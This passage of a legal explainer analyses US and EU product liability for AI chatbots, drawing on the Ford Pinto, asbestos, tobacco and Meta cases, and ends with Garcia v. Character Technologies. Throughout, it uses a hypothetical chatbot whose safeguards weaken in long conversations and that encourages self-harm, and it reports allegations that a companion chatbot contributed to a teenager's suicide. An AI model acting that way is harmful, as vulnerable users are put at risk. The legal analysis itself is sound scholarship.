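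The company also could not rely on section 10 alone if it kept signing up new customers after the test. Those customers would receive a product with a known danger, so the ordinary duty to warn at the time of sale would apply. It is less clear whether each new conversation with an existing user counts as a new supply of the product.

### The chatbot in five states of knowledge

The family's prospects depend on what the company knew and when. The table assumes that the family can prove causation.

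| What the company knew | Negligence | Defective design | Failure to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| It measured the failure before release | Strong claim | Survives if a reasonable safer design existed | Strong claim |
| Staff suspected the failure but did not test for it | Survives if the suspicion called for a test | Survives if the risk was foreseeable and a safer design existed | Survives if the suspicion was specific or a reasonable test would have confirmed it |
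| Nobody suspected it, but a reasonable test would have found it | Survives | Survives if a safer design existed | Survives |
| Nobody could have discovered it | Fails | Survives only where a court applies the consumer-expectations test | Fails, except under a rule like *Beshada* |
| It learned of the failure after release | Survives for what the company did afterward | Depends on what was foreseeable at release | Survives in states with a post-sale duty, if the warning could have come before the death |

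Evidence that the company had measured the risk helps the family most, and it may also support punitive damages. If staff only suspected the problem, the family would look for specific evidence of that suspicion, such as a message in which an engineer noted that safeguards seemed to weaken in long conversations about suicide.

If nobody suspected anything, the two sides argue about what counts as a reasonable test. The size of the test matters when failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 4 in 10,000 long conversations, a developer that tried 1,000 would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures. It would need to try about 7,500 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The family's expert could say that a company with automated testing can run that many cheaply, and the company's expert could say that no competitor ran that many at the time.

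It would be hard to show that this failure was unknowable. *Beshada* describes a hazard as knowable if a scientist could have found it with research or tests available at the time, and testing a chatbot in long conversations requires no new science. The claim that a failure was unknowable is more plausible if the failure appears only when the chatbot interacts with a product that did not yet exist.

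If the company learned of the failure after release, it matters whether it learned before the injury. A test in June cannot support a post-sale warning claim over a death in May, although flagged conversations from April might show that the company should have known earlier.

### Obstacles to a warning claim

Manufacturers generally don't have to warn of obvious or widely known dangers. A developer might argue that, after years of news stories about chatbots and suicide, everyone knows the risk. The family could answer that people can be uneasy about chatbots in general without knowing that this one may encourage self-harm after many hours of use, and that nobody outside the company had seen its test. In most states, a design claim is not ruled out just because the danger was obvious.

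Under the sophisticated-user defense, a manufacturer does not have to warn people about a danger that their training should have taught them. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court accepted the defense against an air-conditioning technician who said that servicing equipment had exposed him to phosgene, a toxic gas. Ordinary chatbot users have no such training. The defense may be more useful against a business that builds its own companion app on the developer's model, and a related California rule lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others if that reliance is reasonable. But an app maker cannot pass on a test result that the developer never gave it, however skilled its engineers are.

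Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Many states have a heeding presumption, under which the court assumes the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. New Jersey courts apply it to workers. In *Whelan*, the court accepted that a man who had replaced asbestos parts would have worn protective gear if the manufacturers had warned him, though at that stage of the case it had to view the evidence in the plaintiff's favor.

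Courts applying California law have generally declined to adopt the presumption, which can matter a great deal. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), for example, a widow alleged that Pfizer should have warned more strongly that its antidepressant Zoloft could lead to suicide. She lost without a trial because she had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed how the prescribing doctor treated her husband. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the ruling in 2004.

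In the chatbot case, the parents of a teenage user could testify that they would have closed the account. That is plausible, but they would be testifying in hindsight, after a death, and the company might have records showing that they or their child had dismissed earlier notices. If the user was an adult in crisis, a sentence on a sign-up screen seems less likely to have made a difference, though a warning during the conversation might have done more.

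The company may also argue that suicide was the user's own act and broke the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally accepted this argument, with exceptions. The test result weakens it because the result gave the company reason to expect self-harm.

Some victims never see a warning because they never use the product. Suppose a user whom the chatbot has encouraged to self-harm deliberately crashes a car and injures another driver. Injured bystanders can sue under strict liability. Anderson, for example, worked near other people who were installing and removing insulation. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders may need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. But to win a failure-to-warn claim, the injured driver would have to show that warning the user, or someone close to the user, would have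 prevented the crash. A claim for negligence or defective design avoids this problem.

A company that warns its users may still have to make the product safer. Under a comment to section 2 of the Restatement, a company must adopt a safer design, if one is reasonable, rather than rely on a warning that would leave a significant risk. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine) ranks designing out the hazard first, then guarding against it, and warning only as a last resort. The Texas Supreme Court followed this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had ignored a prominent warning label and mounted a tire on a wheel of the wrong size, and the tire exploded. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer tire design was available.

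If the chatbot company had published its 4-in-10,000 result, it would therefore have had a good defense to the warning claim but not necessarily to the design claim. Manufacturers can still rely on an adequate warning when they have made the product as safe as they reasonably can. A chatbot developer would have to show that further safeguards did not work or reduced the product's usefulness too much.

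### The European rule

What the company knew matters less to liability in Europe. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that a business first supplies or uses in the EU after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Its definition of a product includes software. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), this ends a dispute about whether the old law covered software, and the new rules also apply to cloud services and AI systems. The rules apply whether or not users pay, but they exempt free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity.

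Only individuals, or those acting for them or taking over their rights, can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property (except property used only for professional purposes), and loss of data not used professionally. A company whose computers an AI agent has damaged would have to claim under a different law.

The family must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the company was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In applying this single test, the court considers foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, any ability of the product to keep learning, and the instructions and labeling, including any missing warning.

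It is uncertain whether a failure rate of 4 in 10,000 would make a chatbot defective. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective without proof that each patient's device had the fault. The family might use that reasoning, but they would need evidence of the normal failure rate for chatbots.

Claimants will also find it easier to get evidence. Many European legal systems give the two sides little access to each other's files. Under the directive, once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, though it can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product is defective, so hiding the test report could hurt the company more than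 producing it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. If a defect is proven and the harm is typical of it, they must presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the chatbot case, it would probably point to other causes of the user's distress. A court may also reduce the award if the user was partly at fault.

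The company's main remaining argument is the development-risk defense. It must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, and its own ignorance is no excuse. In 1997 the Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if it was not common in the industry. A developer that never thought of testing long conversations would therefore lose the defense if existing methods would have revealed the problem. The defense would also fail if the developer ran the test and found the problem, because the result shows that discovery was possible.

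This resembles the *Anderson* rule, but the relevant period can be longer. The directive refers to knowledge when the product went on the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. The wording leaves some doubt about what happens if the defect becomes scientifically discoverable partway through that period. Either way, a developer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the cause was an update within its control, or the lack of a safety update it could have supplied. A company that learned of the self-harm problem after launch and left the chatbot unchanged would be in a weak position.

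### Where European countries stand

Member states must turn the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. By Reed Smith's count in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished, passing its law on October 8 and publishing it in the official gazette on October 27, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but by December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

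If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, claimants generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and claimants may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the development-risk defense, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a Finnish court could hold a developer liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Denmark's draft would let judges order a company to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's would not. A Danish claimant might therefore obtain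 a table of self-harm failures across model versions even if the company had never made one.

Chatbots on the market before December 9, 2026 remain under the old law. Developers update their models so often that courts will probably have to decide when a new version counts as a new product.

The directive also has a gap for AI agents that cause harm during testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and this defence may cover an unreleased model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm before commercial deployment. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether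 to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

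## What have courts done to companies that hid a known danger?

European product liability law generally provides only compensation. In most US states, a jury can also award punitive damages if a company knew of a serious danger and chose to ignore it. In the best-known cases, though, most of the money has come from settlements and bankruptcies, often decades after the company's own staff learned of the problem.

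### When a jury can punish

Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct carried out with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety, even if the defendant didn't wish to hurt anyone. Conscious disregard requires actual awareness of the danger, so constructive knowledge is not enough. A chatbot developer that had measured a self-harm problem before release would therefore be at much greater risk of punitive damages than one that had carelessly failed to test for it.

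Punitive damages also depend on who in the company knew. California allows them against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the conduct, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. The state's Supreme Court defined managing agents in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. A test engineer would rarely qualify, though a head of safety who decides whether models are released might. An engineer's knowledge of a failed test could therefore count as the company's knowledge in a negligence claim but not support punitive damages until someone senior learned of the failure.

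Some other states hold a company liable for punitive damages whenever an employee's conduct on the job deserves them. Nebraska does not allow punitive damages at all, and New Jersey generally caps them at $350,000 or five times the compensatory damages, whichever is greater.

### How much the Constitution allows

The US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional right to due process. In its leading case, *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold cars as new without disclosing pre-sale damage if the repair cost no more than 3 percent of the suggested price. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, discovered that BMW had repainted his car. A jury awarded him $4,000 for the lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court found that $2 million, 500 times the compensation, was still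 too much. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct. Indifference to people's safety counts as more reprehensible than causing a purely financial loss.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer in a case where compensation was $1 million. It wrote that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process, and that when compensation is already substantial, an equal amount in punitive damages may be the most the Constitution allows. The Utah Supreme Court then set the punitive damages at about $9 million.

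In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that jurors may consider the danger to other people when deciding how reprehensible a company's conduct was, but may not punish the company directly for injuring people who are not part of the case. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Oregon courts kept the award after the ruling, and in 2009 the Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal without ruling on the amount. The punitive damages were about 97 times the compensation, so the single-digit ratio is not a strict cap.

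Suppose the self-harm problem in the earlier chatbot example causes five deaths or serious injuries a year, and courts value each at $10 million. One family wins $10 million in compensation and $500 million in punitive damages. A judge applying the ratio from *Campbell* would probably cut the punitive award to $90 million at most, and perhaps to $10 million.

The effect on the company depends on how many victims recover anything. Many never sue, and others cannot prove causation. The table shows the company's average yearly cost if every successful plaintiff receives punitive damages at the same ratio.

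| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | Total per successful claim | If all five recover | If one in five recovers | If one in ten recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $50 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1 | $20 million | $100 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $50 million | $250 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 9 | $100 million | $500 million | $100 million | $50 million |

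As in the earlier example, a safeguard that prevented half of the harm would be worth up to $25 million a year. But if only one victim in five recovers and courts allow punitive damages no larger than compensatory damages, the safeguard would save the company $10 million. If courts allowed punitive damages of four times compensatory damages, it would save the company $25 million, the same as the harm prevented. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), recommend setting punitive damages this way, so that a company's total payments equal the harm it caused. The Supreme Court has been unreceptive to this reasoning. In *Campbell*, the Utah court had partly justified the $145 million award by noting that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases, and the justices replied that this rate had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

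### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, Lilly Gray's new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her injuries, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

Ford knew from its own crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable. Prototypes leaked when struck from behind at 21 miles per hour, and a test at the same speed punctured the tank of a production car. The plaintiffs offered evidence that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing program, testified that senior managers knew of the weakness and went ahead to save money. The jury also saw a report, discussed by managers in April 1971, that recommended waiting until 1976 to install protective devices around or inside fuel tanks,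 which would save the company $20.9 million.

In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), nine years after the crash. The court held that malice included consciously disregarding the probability of injury, and that managers senior enough to bind the company had taken part. Gray's family received about $560,000 but no punitive damages, because California's wrongful-death law did not allow them.

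Many people remember a different document, the Ford memo that Mark Dowie described in *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 article in the magazine Mother Jones. The memo compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. Ford valued each life at about $200,000 and estimated that an $11 improvement to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and bring benefits of only $49.5 million.

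Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for the federal auto-safety regulator about a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo covered cars and light trucks across the industry, not the Pinto in particular, and used the regulator's own figure for the value of a life. It dated from 1973, after the Grimshaw crash, and the judge did not let the jury see it. Schwartz also thought the popular death toll was exaggerated. Dowie had estimated at least 500 deaths, while the regulator had counted 27 in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end collisions. Schwartz did not clear Ford entirely, because the company had turned down inexpensive improvements to the tank's safety.

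He also pointed out that liability under design-defect rules depends on whether the benefits of a safer design justify its cost, but a company may hesitate to tell jurors that it made this comparison because they may see it as trading lives for money. An AI developer that records why it rejected a safeguard has the same problem.

Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats in 1978. Two years later, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in a Pinto.

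### Asbestos

Asbestos manufacturers knew their product could be deadly decades before plaintiffs could prove that they knew. In 1930 two British government investigators reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they examined. Five years later, Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Vandiver Brown, the attorney for Johns-Manville, the largest US manufacturer, agreed that asbestosis, the scarring disease, should receive as little publicity as possible. The two companies and several others then paid for animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on terms that let them control publication.

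By 1949, Johns-Manville knew of specific employees with early signs of asbestosis. Kenneth Smith, a company doctor, had found the signs on the X-rays of seven workers at a Canadian operation. He recommended not telling them while they were still able to work.

The first major ruling against the manufacturers relied on published medical research, not on any of these papers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, upheld an award of about $79,000 for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who died before the case ended. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, with a duty to test their products, so Borel's lawyers did not have to prove that an executive had read the research.

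Simpson's letters came out in discovery in 1977 and helped plaintiffs argue for punitive damages. They left room for dispute because the early research was mainly about factory workers, a point the companies later relied on in *Beshada*. Plaintiffs could reply that a company that knew of the danger in its factories should have checked what happened to its customers. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville* (1986), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld $300,000 in punitive damages, about three times the compensation. The defendants had warned that repeated awards might leave nothing for later victims, but this did not persuade the court to bar punitive damages.

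By then Johns-Manville was already in bankruptcy, having filed in August 1982 when it faced about 16,500 suits and expected many more. A trust set up to pay its victims opened in 1988, but since 1995 it has paid no more than 10 percent of the value it assigns to each claim. *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., RAND Corporation, 2005) estimated that, by the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims against asbestos companies, and defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion. Claimants received only about 42 percent of that, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs.

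### Tobacco

In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at a New York hotel to plan a response. Weeks later they published an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, saying they believed their products were not harmful and promising to support research. But a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had already reviewed the published evidence in 1953 and found it tended to support a link with cancer. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

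For four decades, tobacco companies paid no damages to any individual smoker. They argued that the science was unsettled and that smokers had chosen the risk. The second argument was difficult to rebut after cigarette packs began carrying warnings in 1966. The companies also spent so much on their legal defense that many plaintiffs gave up.

This began to change in 1994. That April, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on leaked Brown & Williamson papers, including Yeaman's memo. States also started suing to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. The argument about personal choice was weaker in these suits because the plaintiffs were states, not people who had chosen to smoke. Minnesota's suit ended in 1998 with a $6.1 billion settlement for the state and forced the companies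 to open archives containing tens of millions of pages. That November, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies expected to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. The four states that had settled separately, including Minnesota, were due about $40 billion more.

The federal government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress had passed mainly to fight organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. On appeal, the companies objected that Kessler had combined what different employees knew. The D.C. Circuit did not need to decide whether she could do that, because the evidence supported a finding that senior people knew the companies' statements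 were false.

Kessler awarded no damages. The government had wanted $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but the appeals court had ruled in 2005 that judges could use the statute's civil remedies only to prevent future violations. She ordered the companies to publish corrections instead, and they disputed the wording for so long that the first ones did not appear until November 2017.

Some smokers also won punitive damages. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury awarded Betty Bullock $850,000 in compensation and $28 billion in punitive damages against Philip Morris. The judge cut the punitive award to $28 million, and a second jury later set it at $13.8 million. In 2011 a California appeals court upheld that amount, about 16 times the compensation, because it considered the company's conduct extremely reprehensible.

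### Social media

Social media companies have faced legal action over their internal research much sooner. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers, and a group of state attorneys general began investigating. They sued Meta, which owns both platforms, in 2023, and the company settled in August 2026.

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that it then shut the project down. Firstpost, citing the filing, reports that an employee had asked whether keeping bad results private would make Meta look like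 the tobacco companies. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection is reasonable, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, but Meta could have run a better study.

The districts, which set out their case in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), also accuse Meta of publishing a half-truth. The Markup (2026) reports the allegation that Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use among 3.1 percent of Facebook users and "mild" problematic use among 55 percent. The company published only the 3.1 percent, as an upper limit on problematic use. Meta could argue that mild problems don't belong in the total, but a parent reading the published figure would not have known that Meta had left them out.

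A jury in Los Angeles was the first to decide an individual's claim. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with her appearance. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers showed the jury a Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." An internal memo showed that 11-year-olds were much more likely to keep returning to Instagram than to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which did not mention social media as a cause. The jurors had to find only that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor", not that the platforms were the sole cause.

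On March 25, 2026, the jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation. It also found that both Meta and YouTube had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" (Fox Business, *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*) and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The punitive damages totaled $3 million, the same as the compensation, which is well within the constitutional limit.

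Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she rejected the companies' defense under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, because the claims concerned design. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), an announcement by K.G.M.'s side, quotes Kuhl's finding that Meta had never adequately warned of the harms to minors. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies have appealed, so the verdict is not final.

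New Mexico's attorney general won far more by using a consumer-protection statute. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram (Newsday, 2026). The penalty was $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). The state didn't have to prove how much each child had lost, and the usual ratio of punitive damages to compensation didn't apply.

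In August, the judge in the same case ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million to address the harm. That brought the total to $942 million. But the judge would not order the company to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Such an order might have put Meta at an unreasonable competitive disadvantage and conflicted with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

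### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of illegally collecting data from children under 13, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey also led claims that it had misled the public about safety. Although the states had not brought a failure-to-warn claim, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said before trial that they could present evidence of what Meta knew but did not say, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026). Internal research can therefore support a deception claim even without a failure-to-warn claim.

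In the states' child safety trial against Meta, former employee Arturo Béjar testified that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company admitted (Michigan Public, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app. They said he had promoted it publicly although few teenagers used it. MLex (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Meta had wrongly redacted business advice from its lawyers as if it were legal advice.

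Meta settled on August 26, in the trial's second week. *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (Insurance Journal, 2026) helps explain why news reports gave different totals. Meta must pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to about $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and make their own payments. A separate agreement with Texas, worth up to $1 billion, brings the maximum to about $18 billion. Meta denied the allegations and did not admit liability. Gonzalez Rogers approved the main settlement within hours.

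The guaranteed amount averages about $1.2 billion a year, and Meta had earned around $16 billion in the previous quarter. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that it was "hardly a body blow". Meta had calculated that losing the trial could cost as much as $1.4 trillion, because penalties add up across millions of young users.

Meta also agreed to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and an independent auditor with broad access to information. Only a parent can lift the time restrictions. A court order will also prohibit Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. California counts 51 attorneys general in the agreement, while Meta (2026) counts 52, probably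 because Meta includes Texas.

The settlement did not resolve most private claims. At the time, Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok faced more than 3,000 injury claims from individuals and families and about 1,300 suits by school districts. A second Los Angeles trial was due to start in the fall, but Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap then settled on November 2 (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

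### Is AI like tobacco?

Commentators already talk about AI's "Big Tobacco moment". These four histories are useful for showing which kinds of evidence mattered and why. They are a poor guide to how often plaintiffs win, because they are famous for ending badly for the companies.

Internal tests seem to be the evidence that carries over best to AI cases. Ford's crash tests identified a particular car, a weak part and a speed at which it failed. An AI developer's test report can be just as specific about a model, a type of conversation and a failure rate. If a senior manager read the report and released the model without a reasonable safeguard, a plaintiff would have the beginnings of a case for punitive damages. The plaintiff would still have to show that the decision was despicable, not just mistaken. Developers that added other safeguards or consulted outside experts would have a reasonable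 defense.

Earlier cases also involved public reassurance. The tobacco companies denied the danger in general, while the claims against Meta were often about narrower statements, such as a published percentage or a description of a safety tool. AI developers are more likely to have trouble with narrower statements. For example, a developer might tell parents that its chatbot handles conversations about suicide safely when its own tests show that it often fails to do so after an hour of conversation. Some plaintiffs suing AI developers have made claims about safety assurances, but a court would have to compare each statement with what the company knew at the time.

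Delayed disclosure may matter less for AI than it did for cigarettes. The tobacco companies kept damaging research private for decades, partly because few outsiders could see it. AI developers publish many of their own test results, outside researchers can test public models, and several states now require incident reports. But a developer can still harm people by waiting a few weeks, since it may add millions of users in that time.

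The comparison with tobacco is weakest on denial. Cigarette executives said publicly that their products had not been proven harmful, while the heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so it would be hard to accuse them of hiding the general possibility of catastrophe. But a company that is open about one danger can still conceal another. Openness also does not rule out punitive damages, because a company can consciously disregard a danger without lying about it. Ford was liable for knowingly selling a dangerous car, so the Pinto may be a better comparison than tobacco for a developer that openly describes a serious risk and releases the product anyway.

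Causation could also be harder to prove in AI cases. Only asbestos causes asbestosis, and studies of large populations showed that smoking greatly increased the risk of lung cancer. Depression and suicide have many causes, and researchers have had much less time to study AI's effects on them. The K.G.M. verdict shows that a jury may still find a company responsible. However, the verdict is under appeal, and K.G.M. had used the platforms for more than a decade.

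The largest difference is that the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. People cannot sue in tort over deaths in a future catastrophe, and courts normally award punitive damages only on top of compensation for an injury. If a catastrophe did happen, the developer might be unable to pay even a small part of the losses. Johns-Manville's victims had this problem too, but their disease developed over decades, which gave the company time to reorganize and keep earning money to pay them. Some scholars have proposed punitive damages for near misses to deal with risks too large to insure, but courts have not adopted the idea.

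State consumer-protection law could apply earlier, because an attorney general can seek penalties for deceptive statements without proving that the model has injured anyone. California's unfair-competition statute, for example, allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated a misleading safety claim shown to a million Californians as a million violations, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges can count violations differently and would probably impose far less.

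## How has AI companies' knowledge been used against them in court so far?

Injured people, their families and state attorneys general now routinely allege that AI companies knew their products were dangerous. Judges have rarely had to decide whether the companies knew, because most rulings come early in a case, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The best-known case settled before either side had to prove anything.

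### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to his family's complaint, he became addicted to it and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed.

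The judge discussed knowledge mainly in relation to Google. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked there on an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. The complaint says that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. Shazeer and De Freitas then left to start their own company, which Google later supplied with computing services. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company and rehired both founders.

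Garcia argued that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so showing that Google should have known isn't enough. Conway held that if Garcia described the internal reports and employee research accurately, they could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Conway relied on an appeals court ruling about Wells Fargo, whose investigator had looked into a customer later accused of running a Ponzi scheme.

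The comparison with Wells Fargo is imperfect because the bank's investigator had examined the customer's own accounts, while Google's employees had studied an earlier model before Character.AI existed. Goldman adds in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done about the problem after 2021. If Google believed the concern had been dealt with, the inference of actual knowledge might no longer hold.

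Google also objected that nobody can aid and abet a product-liability violation, because strict liability doesn't require knowledge. Conway disagreed, reasoning that Garcia did not have to show that Character Technologies knew of the defect but could still try to show that Google did. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker.

The failure-to-warn claim got much less attention. Conway let it proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning in it. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

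The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so Google never had to answer the allegation with evidence. That October, Character.AI declared bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) notes that the company had faced several suits over the deaths of minors and had struggled to earn revenue. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company. People with unsettled claims may now gain more from a legal theory that holds a wealthy partner such as Google liable than from one that applies only to the startup.

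### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

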